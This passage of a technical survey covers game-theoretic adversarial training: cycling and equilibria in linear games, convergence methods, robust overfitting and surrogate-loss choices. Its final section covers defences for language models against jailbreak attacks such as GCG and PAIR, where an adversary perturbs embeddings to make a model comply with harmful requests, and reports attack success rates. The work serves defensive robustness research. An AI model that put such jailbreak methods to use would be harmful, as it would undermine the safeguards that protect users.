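The payoff after each attack can stay constant while the players' strategies keep cycling, as a small zero-sum game shows. The learner picks a number w and the adversary picks a number δ, both between −1 and 1, and the adversary's payoff is wδ. If they take turns playing best responses, the adversary picks 1, the learner replies with −1, the adversary switches to −1, the learner switches to 1, and so on forever. The payoff is exactly 1 after every adversary move, so a stopping rule based on that payoff, like the one in Chivukula and Liu's evolutionary game, would end play almost at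 once. The only equilibrium is w = 0 and δ = 0, and neither player ever picks 0.

The learner and the adversary can also settle on moves that aren't their best. A learning rate close to zero barely changes the weights, and a gradient attack stuck at a local maximum keeps finding the same perturbation even if another would do more damage.

### A linear game in which retraining goes back and forth

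Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that this cycling can happen in a simple classification problem. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and a list of features. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i has an average value of yμᵢ. The adversary can change every feature by up to ε at no charge. The learner chooses a linear classifier w to minimise

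average of max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ)) + κ‖w‖²

The first term is the hinge loss and the second is weight decay with coefficient κ. The adversary maximises the same quantity, so the game is zero-sum.

Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then shift its average to zero or past it. The strongest attack on a linear classifier is δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ), which shifts every input of a class by the same vector.

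Suppose there is one feature, which always equals 0.5y, with ε = 1 and κ = 0.5:

1. On unaltered data, the learner's best weight is 0.5.
2. The adversary subtracts y, so the feature becomes −0.5y. The learner retrains and gets −0.5.
3. The adversary now adds y to the original feature, which becomes 1.5y. The learner retrains and gets 2/3.
4. The adversary subtracts y again, and the weight returns to −0.5.

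Each retrained classifier labels every currently perturbed input correctly and gets every input wrong under the next attack.

The same thing happens to any non-robust feature. If its weight is positive, the attack moves its average to the wrong side of zero, and the retrained weight is zero or negative. Each round therefore changes the weight vector by at least the length of the vector of non-robust weights, so training can converge only if those weights approach zero.

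Balcan and colleagues show that alternating attack and retraining can fail to converge. Their example combines one robust feature, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise, with many weak features, each with an average μ below ε/2. An attack moves each weak feature's average to μ − ε or μ + ε, both further from zero than μ. The attacked features therefore predict the label better than the original ones, at least until the adversary changes direction. With enough weak features and strong enough weight decay, the learner keeps relying on the weak features and its weights never converge.

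### The equilibrium and how to reach it

The game has a pure equilibrium. The adversary moves each robust feature by the full ε towards the other class, but moves each non-robust feature only far enough to make its average zero in both classes. The learner gives these non-robust features no weight because they are useless to it, so the adversary gains nothing by moving them differently. In the one-feature example, the adversary subtracts 0.5y and the learner sets w = 0.

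Balcan and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the learner puts zero weight on non-robust features. Roughly, an adversary playing a best response would make any nonzero weight on them useless or harmful, so removing it would reduce the weight-decay penalty without raising the hinge loss. They also prove that all equilibria have the same classifier.

This equilibrium requires the adversary to shift features that the classifier ignores, without increasing classification error. As in Pinot and colleagues' game, any penalty on perturbation size therefore rules it out.

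The variant that converges is Optimal Adversarial Training (OAT). It substitutes the formula for the worst attack into the loss, so the learner minimises

average of max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁) + κ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attack now changes with the weights during minimisation. This objective is convex with a single minimum, which is the equilibrium classifier, so standard optimisation methods can find it.

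In a synthetic test with 2,000 weak features, μ = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and p = 0.7, alternating training classified 100% of unaltered inputs correctly but none robustly. OAT scored 70% on both measures, the most that the robust feature alone can achieve. These settings do not meet the theorem's condition for non-convergence, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, with a maximum-norm budget of 64/255. After ten rounds, OAT was about 80% accurate under attack, compared with 20% for alternating training. Alternating training also changed the weights almost three times as much per round as OAT did. At a budget of 96/255, accuracy was about 50% for OAT and zero for alternating training. At 128/255, it was zero for both.

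Those MNIST runs took five gradient steps on the weights after each attack. With one step, alternating training and OAT had similar accuracy under attack. A second step lowered alternating training's accuracy by 10 points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. Balcan and colleagues found this surprising, but the gradients explain it. As long as no weight is zero, the gradient with the attack held fixed equals the gradient of the OAT objective, so the first step is the same in both methods. Later steps still use the old attack and can carry a weight past zero, where the attack should have changed direction.

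Their theorem assumes that both players find a full best response each round. It therefore applies more directly to methods that retrain the network fully between attacks, such as Chivukula and Liu's, than to Mądry and colleagues' loop, which updates the weights once per attack.

### A squared price can stop the cycle

An adversary with a hard limit of ε on each feature's perturbation moves a feature by the full ε, however small the feature's weight w is. If the adversary's payoff instead subtracts λ times the squared perturbation, it moves the feature by |w|/(2λ), so the perturbation shrinks with the weight.

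In the one-feature example, as long as the hinge loss is active, retraining then turns a weight w into

(0.5 − w/(2λ)) / (2κ)

With κ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the weights run 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, approaching an equilibrium at 1/3. Each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1/(4λκ), so play converges near the equilibrium only if λκ is above 1/4. At λ = 0.4, λκ is only 0.2, so the adversary overreacts and the weight swings back and forth without converging.

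A price on the plain norm does not have this calming effect, because the adversary's response still jumps when |w| passes λ.

### Averaging, fictitious play and extragradient steps

In a zero-sum game, the average of past play can approach an equilibrium even if the latest moves never do. In fictitious play, each player plays a best response to the full record of the other's moves, as if the opponent were drawing one of them at random. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these records converge to a mixed equilibrium in any zero-sum game with finitely many moves. In the game with payoff wδ, both players' averages approach zero.

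Another approach uses regret, which is how much better a player would have done per round, on average, by always playing the best single move in hindsight. Suppose that after T rounds the learner's regret is r₁ and the adversary's is r₂. If each player draws one of its past moves at random, neither can gain more than r₁ + r₂ by switching. Several algorithms drive regret towards zero, so their averaged play approaches equilibrium. The latest moves can still cycle, as Balcan and colleagues note, citing earlier work on a common family of these algorithms.

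For a neural network, averaged play means storing the networks from many rounds and picking one at random for each input. Averaging their weights into a single network takes much less storage, but the guarantee then holds only if the loss is convex in the weights. Low regret is also hard to ensure, because finding the best network in hindsight is another non-convex problem.

This argument still holds when the adversary is penalized for perturbation size, even if the learner's payoff includes no matching reward, because the learner's regret is the same either way. In other general-sum games, low regret guarantees less. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the outcome as a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' moves may be correlated and no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move.

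Extragradient steps are meant to make the players' moves themselves converge. Each player takes a trial gradient step, computes the gradient at the trial point, then uses that gradient to step from the original point. This lets each player respond to the other's anticipated move.

Suppose play in the wδ game starts 0.1 from equilibrium, with a step size of 0.5. If the players take turns making ordinary gradient steps, they keep circling the equilibrium. If they move simultaneously, they are 0.93 away after 20 steps. After 20 extragradient steps, they are 0.013 away.

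For a smooth payoff that is convex in the learner's move and concave in the adversary's, extragradient with small enough steps converges to an equilibrium. If the payoff is strongly convex and strongly concave, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor each step. Each step requires two gradient computations. The guarantee does not cover ordinary neural networks, where the payoff is neither convex nor concave in this way.

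### Why there is no general method for neural networks

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies what can be computed without convexity. A full equilibrium may not exist. For example, suppose one player picks x to minimise (x − y)² and the other picks y to maximise it, with x and y both between 0 and 1. The first player always wants to match the second, and the second always wants to move away from the first. Even deciding whether an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

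They therefore consider a local equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small tolerance with a small change. For smooth payoffs, such an equilibrium always exists if the changes are small enough relative to the tolerance. But finding one is PPAD-complete, about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general finite game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

Daskalakis and colleagues also consider methods that, like neural network training, use only the payoff's values and gradients. In the worst case, the number of evaluations these methods need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. By contrast, gradient descent can find a local minimum of a smooth function with a number of evaluations that grows only in proportion to the smoothness constant divided by the tolerance.

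Their hard examples use joint constraints, in which one player's move limits what the other may do. Adversarial training has no such constraints, because the allowed perturbations do not depend on the weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player chooses freely from its own cube. The perturbations allowed by a maximum-norm budget form such a cube.

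Bernasconi and Castiglioni connect the difficulty to cycling. Gradient descent lowers the same function at every step, so it cannot return to where it started. When one player descends and the other ascends, generally no single quantity keeps falling.

These are worst-case results about smooth functions, and the losses of real networks may be much easier. A large enough penalty on the squared norm of the perturbation also avoids the problem by making the adversary's payoff strongly concave. A learner who moves first needs only a low worst-case loss, which does not require an equilibrium.

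### When the adversary has several best responses

Even when the attack finds a worst perturbation, the weight update may not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justified the update with a corollary of Danskin's theorem, which says that lowering the loss at a worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that this corollary is false because it can fail when several perturbations are tied for worst. It does hold when the worst perturbation is unique.

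The counterexample is the game with payoff wδ. At w = 0, every δ gives the same payoff, so an attack may return δ = 1. The learner's gradient step then lowers w, which raises the worst-case loss |w| above zero for any step size.

The problem can also arise when the learner, unlike in that example, is not already at the minimum. Suppose a classifier has two weights, a and b, and the adversary has two perturbations, which cause losses of a + 2b and a − 2b. The worst-case loss is a + 2|b|. At b = 0, both perturbations cause equal loss. A gradient step of size η against the first perturbation lowers a by η and b by 2η, which raises the worst-case loss by 3η, even though lowering a alone would have reduced it.

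By Danskin's theorem, the loss's rate of change in any direction is the largest of the rates for the tied perturbations. A good update must therefore lower the loss for all of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), combines the gradients from several perturbations to find the steepest such direction. In the example with two weights, the combination is an equal average, which leaves b unchanged.

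Exact ties may be rare in a network, but a finite step can cause the same trouble when two perturbations are nearly tied. Slides on the work of Robey and colleagues show that, for the same image, attacks from different starting points find clearly different perturbations that have similar losses.

On CIFAR-10, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, DDi was more stable than PGD training and raised robustness faster early on. PGD training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

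### Guarantees for very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with any number of layers, trained by gradient descent that keeps the weights within a small distance of their random starting values. They proved that if the network is wide enough, the training loss under attack comes, at some step, within a chosen tolerance of the lowest worst-case loss available in that region.

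The output of a very wide network is almost linear in its weights when they are close to their starting values. The loss on any fixed set of perturbed inputs is then almost convex in the weights, so gradient descent has low regret no matter how the perturbations change from step to step. The proof therefore works for any attack, including one whose perturbations change abruptly as the weights change.

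The drawback of that generality is that the guarantee covers only the attack used in training. If that attack does nothing, the theorem describes ordinary training. The theorem also requires a loss that is smooth and convex in the network's output, and inputs scaled to length 1. Its guarantee covers only the training data.

The required width is far larger than those used in practice. It grows with the sixteenth power of the number of layers and the inverse seventh power of the tolerance. For three layers, a tolerance of 0.1 and a region of radius parameter 1, it is about 4 × 10¹⁴ units per layer, ignoring constant factors. Gao and colleagues also show that a robust classifier exists near the starting weights, but their bound on the width needed for this grows exponentially with the input dimension.

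Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) removes the step that forces ReLU networks to stay near their starting weights. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, by Mianjy and Arora, bounds the number of training steps for two-layer networks of any width, but only for linearly separable data.

*Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) derives the exact path of stochastic gradient descent under L2 attacks in high dimensions. Under a stability condition, both the ordinary and the adversarial loss approach fixed limits. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies larger steps than most theory of these dynamics, which, even in work from 2025, assumes steps that are infinitesimal or exponentially small in the dimension. Step size matters greatly in practice, as robust overfitting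 shows.

### Robust overfitting

Longer runs usually help in ordinary training, but in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute this problem, called robust overfitting, to a shift in the balance between the adversary and the learner.

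In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the usual cut in the learning rate partway through training triggered overfitting. Overfitting began immediately whenever they made a cut, and larger cuts made it worse. Without a cut, accuracy under attack stayed roughly level until the end of training.

Their explanation is that smaller steps let the learner memorise individual attacked images. Suppose the attack adds a faint cat-like pattern to a picture of a dog. Once the step size is cut, the learner can fit many more such images, and it learns that the cat-like pattern means "dog". At test time, an attack can make the learner classify a cat as a "dog" by adding more of a pattern that cats already have.

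Wang and colleagues tested the memorisation directly. They collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the data). After epoch 150, the network still got fewer than 25% of them right without a cut, but most of them right with one.

The explanation also leads to a less obvious prediction. If the network often misclassified attacked dogs as cats in training before the cut, it should more often misclassify attacked cats as dogs in testing afterwards. The correlation between these two kinds of error did grow steadily after the cut, and it stayed near zero without one.

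Overfitting was most severe at a training perturbation budget of about 10 on the 0–255 scale and declined at larger budgets. Wang and colleagues argue that a weak adversary leaves little to memorise, while a very strong one produces images too hard to memorise.

They therefore tried to restore the balance with ReBAT, which cuts the learning rate by less and keeps the network's predictions close to those made with a running average of its past weights. ReBAT++ also strengthens the attack after the cut. The table shows results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8, with AutoAttack generating the attacked images. The best checkpoint is the one that did best on attacked validation images.

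| Training | Unaltered, final | Attacked, best checkpoint | Attacked, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 84.7% | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary, with averaged weights | 84.9% | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| ReBAT | 81.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| ReBAT++ | 78.9% | 51.5% | 51.4% |

ReBAT almost eliminates the decline, at the cost of about three points on unaltered images. Averaging the weights alone does not prevent it.

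The "balance" is a steady level of accuracy, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether it is an equilibrium. Even if training did converge, robust overfitting could still occur, because the game is played on the training images. A learner that has memorised those images can be close to an equilibrium of the training game and still do badly on new ones.

Wang and colleagues used only hard limits on perturbation size. A squared-norm penalty with a fixed weight could make the imbalance worse, because the adversary would barely alter an image once the learner had memorised it and the loss gradient at that image had become small.

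## Should both players optimise the same loss?

Most training methods replace the 0-1 error with the same surrogate loss for both players, usually cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy suits the learner but not the adversary, and that each player should have its own loss.

### A higher loss without an error

A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 (about 0.69), so cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the 0-1 error. If the learner pushes this bound close to zero, the error must also be close to zero. But the adversary can raise the bound without causing any errors.

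Robey and colleagues give an example with three classes. An input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier's scores are −x₂ for class 1, −x₁ for class 2 and x₁ for class 3. The input (0, −1) belongs to class 1 and gets scores of 1, 0 and 0. The adversary has an L2 budget of 0.8, and both of these perturbations use all of it:

| Perturbation | Scores | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
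|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 38%, 31%, 31% | 0.970 | 1 (correct) |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 40%, 15%, 45% | 0.920 | 3 (wrong) |

The perturbation (0, 0.8) gives the highest cross-entropy within the budget. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy perfectly therefore chooses it and causes no error, even though another perturbation within the budget would have caused one. This can happen because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, whereas an error requires one other label to have a higher probability than the correct one.

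With more than two classes, an attack that maximises cross-entropy can miss an error, and the problem can get worse as the number of classes grows. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) shows that with K classes, a correctly classified input can have a cross-entropy of almost ln K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. A misclassified input can have a cross-entropy as low as 0.69. With two classes, the ranges for correctly classified and misclassified inputs don't overlap, so an attack that finds the exact maximum of cross-entropy finds an error whenever one exists.

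### A separate loss for the adversary

Robey and colleagues have the adversary maximise a margin, which is a wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. If any perturbation within the budget causes an error, the one with the largest margin over all wrong labels does too. Their training method, BETA-AT, works as follows:

1. For each wrong label, start a separate perturbation within the budget.
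2. Take gradient steps that raise that label's margin, pulling the perturbation back whenever it leaves the budget or the valid pixel range.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin.
4. Holding that perturbation fixed, adjust the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

In the three-class example, aiming for class 3 leads to (0.57, 0.57), which causes an error, and aiming for class 2 leads to the mirror image of that point, which works equally well.

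The first three steps also form an attack, called BETA. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps against nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available. The networks' accuracy under BETA was within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of their accuracy under AutoAttack, and BETA ran about five times as fast. But APGD-T, an older attack that also targets one wrong label at a time, did at least as well on all nine networks. The results support attacking labels separately.

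The training experiments compared BETA-AT with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a maximum-norm budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows the accuracy of the best and final checkpoints under a 40-step PGD attack and under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training | Unaltered, final | PGD, best | PGD, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
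| PGD, 10 steps | 83.2% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 86.7% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 81.7% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps, BETA-AT almost eliminated robust overfitting, but at the best checkpoint it was no more robust than PGD training. The size of the decline it avoided also depends on the attack, since PGD training lost 6.5 points under the PGD attack but only 1.7 under APGD. Oddly, the final PGD-trained network did better under APGD, which is normally the stronger attack, than under PGD.

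Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the shared surrogate loss. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' ReBAT nearly eliminated it by changing how the learner updates its weights. BETA-AT needs far more computation per weight update than PGD training. With ten classes, it builds nine perturbations per image, so ten steps require about 90 gradient computations instead of 10.

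### What a shared loss still guarantees

Robey and colleagues also claim that training against a cross-entropy adversary guarantees no improvement in robustness. This is too strong if the adversary finds the true maximum. For any input,

worst 0-1 error ≤ (cross-entropy at the largest-margin perturbation)/0.69 ≤ (worst cross-entropy)/0.69

In the three-class example, these numbers are 1, 1.33 and 1.40. So a learner that drives the worst cross-entropy close to zero still brings the worst error close to zero. The bound is tighter if the adversary uses the margin, but the ordinary bound is also valid. The mismatch matters more in testing, where every error that the attack misses makes the network look more robust than it is.

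A shared loss also makes the weight update easier to justify. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to BETA-AT, because the perturbation maximises something other than the learner's loss. Changing the weights changes which perturbation the adversary chooses, and the learner's update doesn't account for this.

Both players could instead share the margin. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, study a zero-sum game in which the learner commits to a network and the adversary then attacks it. Their conditions are:

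- The learner chooses among networks of one fixed structure, with weights inside a bounded range.
- The loss is a continuous function of the network's scores.
- The adversary has a hard budget and can choose any perturbation within it for each input.

Under these conditions, they prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists and that its network is the exact solution of standard adversarial training. Neither player has to randomise. They also state that if the loss is the largest margin of any wrong label, the equilibrium network has the highest adversarial accuracy of any network with the same structure. Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly whatever perturbation the adversary chooses.

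The first part of the proof correctly shows that any perturbation that maximises the margin also maximises the 0-1 error, which matches Robey and colleagues' result for the adversary. The last step assumes that the network with the lowest average margin loss also makes the fewest errors, which need not be true.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose 60% of inputs are As at 0.2, 40% are Bs at 0.8, and the adversary can move each input by 0.1. The classifier labels x as A if sx + t is positive, where s and t must lie between −1 and 1. Two of the possible classifiers are:

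- 0.5 − x, which classifies every input correctly under attack. The correct label always leads by at least 0.2, so the average margin loss is −0.2.
- 1 − x, which labels everything A. Under attack, the As are right by 0.7 and the Bs are wrong by 0.3, so the average margin loss is −0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.3.

The second classifier is the learner's equilibrium choice because it has the lowest average margin loss of all the allowed classifiers. Its adversarial accuracy is 60%, although another allowed classifier reaches 100%. The margin loss keeps falling as the margin grows on inputs that are already safe, so large margins on the As make up for the errors on the Bs.

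Cross-entropy limits this reward because it cannot fall below zero. If s and t can range from −10 to 10, the corresponding classifiers are 5 − 10x and 10 − 10x. Their average cross-entropies under attack are 0.13 and 1.22, so a learner using cross-entropy chooses the first, which is the accurate one. The margin loss is still lower for the second. With the original limits of −1 and 1, cross-entropy is also slightly lower for the classifier that labels everything A, at 0.584 against 0.598, because neither classifier can be confident enough.

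### Which losses can the learner trust?

Le and colleagues prove that a loss can rank classifiers by worst-case error on every dataset and at every budget only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 error, plus at most a constant for each label. No smooth surrogate meets this condition. For cross-entropy and several margin losses, they also prove that at any positive budget there is a dataset on which the loss is lower for a classifier that is nearly always wrong under attack than for one that is always right. Both results cover hard budgets and budgets shared across inputs.

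These are worst cases, and the proofs use artificial datasets and classifiers. Le and colleagues also compared one trained CIFAR-10 network with eight others. One of the eight had higher accuracy under attack than the first network but also higher cross-entropy, so such reversals occur with real networks too.

It may be enough for the learner that any classifier with near-minimal loss also has near-minimal error, even if the loss doesn't rank every pair of classifiers correctly. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) studies this weaker property, called adversarial consistency, for two classes and a hard budget. No convex loss, including cross-entropy, has this property for all data.

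In the standard counterexample, the two classes are equally common and have the same uniform distribution over a ball whose radius equals the adversary's budget. The classifier scores A 0.01 higher than B everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it scores B 0.01 higher. The adversary can move any A to the centre and keep any B away from it, so the classifier is wrong on every input. Yet its average cross-entropy under attack is 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693, even though labelling every input A would halve the error.

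A capped loss avoids this failure. One such loss is 1 for every error and falls steadily to 0 as the correct label's lead grows to a chosen size. The classifier in the counterexample then has a loss of 1, compared with 0.5 for one that confidently labels everything A. For losses with the consistency property, Frank proves that the learner's excess error is at most a constant times its excess loss.

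Convex losses are inconsistent only in unusual cases. If the data have a smooth density, these losses are consistent as long as the best robust classifier is essentially unique. These results assume that the learner can use any function as a classifier, so they don't rule out the failure in the example with bounded weights. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) accounts for restrictions on the set of classifiers and proves bounds for smooth adversarial losses with more than two classes.

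Researchers still use one loss for both players. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) again argues for separate objectives, but the adversarial training experiment in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) defines both players' objectives with cross-entropy.

### Combining payoffs for unaltered and attacked inputs

The learner may also want to do well on unaltered inputs. Gao, Liu and Yu add the ordinary loss to the adversarial one, so that the learner minimises

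adversarial loss + β × ordinary loss

for some positive β. The ordinary loss doesn't depend on the perturbation, so the adversary's best response stays the same. They prove that, compared with training on the adversarial loss alone, the combined objective cannot lower the adversarial loss or raise the ordinary one.

A network trained to minimise the adversarial loss alone reaches the lowest possible value of that loss, so a network trained on the combined objective cannot improve on it. The second network also cannot have a higher ordinary loss than the first, because the first would then do better on the combined objective, which the second minimises. This proof holds for any dataset, but it applies to losses, not accuracy. Gao, Liu and Yu also claim that the combined objective cannot raise adversarial accuracy, but that claim relies on the flawed theorem about the margin loss.

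It may be possible to improve ordinary accuracy with almost no loss of adversarial accuracy. Small changes to the weights often change none of the labels a network gives attacked images, so many networks can share the same adversarial accuracy. Gao, Liu and Yu trained two small CIFAR-10 networks with the margin loss, then retrained them on unaltered images while limiting changes to the weights to 3%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 45.7% to 46.8% for one network and from 72.2% to 75.4% for the other. Adversarial accuracy fell by no more than 0.06 points. They used 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the gains may be smaller on new images.

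### What to set against the perturbation price

The choice of loss matters even more when the adversary's payoff penalises perturbation length. In the three-class example, the shortest perturbation that causes an error is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. But an adversary that maximises cross-entropy at each length causes no error until the length reaches 1.

Carlini and Wagner found a similar difference on MNIST in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. When they tried every wrong label and kept the easiest, the perturbation's average L2 norm was 1.94 with a margin loss and 2.46 with cross-entropy, and both attacks always succeeded. An attack that used a margin between probabilities instead of raw scores succeeded only 80% of the time.

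Carlini and Wagner's margin stops rewarding the adversary once it has caused an error, so from then on the attack only shortens the perturbation, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out. But the adversary may still attack inputs that it would leave alone under the 0-1 error. Suppose the margin rises by 2 per unit moved and λ = 1. The adversary gains from every unit up to the boundary, so it will move an input 5 units to cause one error. With the 0-1 error, causing an error adds only 1 to its payoff, so it would never move an input more than 1 unit.

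It is better for the adversary to use the margin to search for a perturbation and the 0-1 error to decide whether to apply it. For each wrong label, the adversary looks for the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier predict that label. It then takes the shortest of these, with length d, and applies it only if the gain from causing an error, 1, exceeds the perturbation penalty, λd. The learner then reduces cross-entropy on the resulting inputs, with no penalty term in its loss.

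Le and colleagues tested an attack built on this principle, with a shared budget instead of a penalty on perturbation size. It uses score margins to find nearby errors, then divides the budget among the images to cause as many errors as possible. They limited the average squared maximum norm of the perturbations and tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 network that was 84.6% accurate on unaltered images. An earlier attack designed for shared budgets reduced accuracy to 46.7%, and theirs reduced it to 25.2%. Applying their allocation method to the earlier attack's perturbations gave 31.4%, so better allocation explains much of the difference. With a separate hard budget for each image, their search left accuracy at 58.5%, compared with 55.5% for AutoAttack.

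Le and colleagues used this attack only for testing. Robey and colleagues and Gao, Liu and Yu trained only against hard budgets, so their results don't show how well a learner would train against an adversary that uses the margin to search for perturbations and is penalised for their size.

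## What takes the place of the L2 cost for language models and agents?

An adversary can change a picture by tiny amounts because a picture is a list of numbers, but it can't do the same to a text, which is a list of tokens (words and word fragments) with nothing halfway between them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that blending tokens directly is meaningless and that finding the most damaging change to a text is a hard combinatorial problem.

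We can still compute an L2 norm for text. If each token is a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, replacing one token with another always gives a change of length √2. In "the drug is safe", replacing "safe" with "harmless" is therefore as large a change as replacing it with "lethal". The norm depends only on how many tokens are replaced. That was enough for Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, whose payoff fell slightly with each added word, but it cannot ensure that the altered text still has the same correct answer.

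Researchers have mostly taken one of two approaches. Some keep the L2 norm but apply it inside the model, to the numbers that represent the text. Others use a second model to write the altered text and penalise that model for departing from its usual behaviour.

### Perturbing a model's internal representations

A language model first turns each token into a vector called an embedding, which then passes through many layers. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) proposed training against perturbations of these embeddings. The adversary wants the model to comply with a harmful request. In the version that Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study, it solves

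max over δ of log p(harmful response | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

where E(x) is the list of embeddings for the request x. The learner then makes a safe response more likely relative to the harmful one, and also trains on ordinary questions so that it stays useful. This is close to Mądry and colleagues' loop, with PGD running on embeddings and a hard budget for each token. Fu and Wang set ε at 0.05, which lets the total L2 norm reach 0.5 on a request of 100 tokens.

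Latent adversarial training does the same to deeper layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbs four layers at once, each with its own hard L2 bound. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a bound of 6.0 for this kind of training. That figure is hard to compare with Fu and Wang's 0.05 because the size of the internal vectors depends on the model and the layer. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) partly avoids this problem by setting the bound at 5–10% of the average embedding's length.

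Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with plain training to refuse harmful requests on Llama-3-8B. Perturbing embeddings and deeper layers cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, from 14.3% to 3.3%. The success rate of GCG, which searches for text that need not be readable, fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama-2, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a defence that searches for real adversarial text during training.

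The loss of usefulness can be much larger. In Fu and Wang's tests, embedding-space training cut GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the model's win rate against an older reference model fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. They add a penalty that evens out how strongly the embedding matrix stretches different directions. The penalty raised Mistral-7B's win rate to 29.1% at about the same robustness to GCG, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 45.7% to 29.7%.

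Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, report an even worse case, in which latent adversarial training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless requests that look harmful from 92.4% to 0.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 99.8% compliance, but they used Llama-3-8B and a different set of harmless requests, and it is hard to say which difference matters most.

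Most perturbed embeddings correspond to no text, so it is not obvious why training on them should protect against attacks that use real text. Fu and Wang give a partial explanation by proving an upper bound on the error under input attacks for a simplified linear model that learns regression tasks from examples in its input. The bound shrinks as the embedding budget grows, if the embedding matrix stays the same. But training can change that matrix, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) doesn't rely on embedding perturbations alone and also trains on real adversarial text.

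One method does use an adjustable price, but reverses the usual payoff. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, want a model to answer equally well however a user phrases a question. Their adversary maximises

‖δ‖₂ − λ(|change in loss| − tolerance)

so it gains from a longer perturbation and pays for changing the model's loss. The idea is that a faithful paraphrase should barely change the loss, while the paraphrases that a model handles worst tend to lie far from the original in its hidden layers. That second link is modest, with a correlation of 0.36 between distance and lost performance. During the attack, λ rises when the change in loss exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise. Training this way raised the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The adversary is looking for large perturbations that do little damage, which may be why the gains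 are small.

### Penalising departures from a reference model

The other approach gives the adversary a probability distribution π over possible texts or actions, and compares it with the distribution π₀ of a reference model, usually the adversary before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

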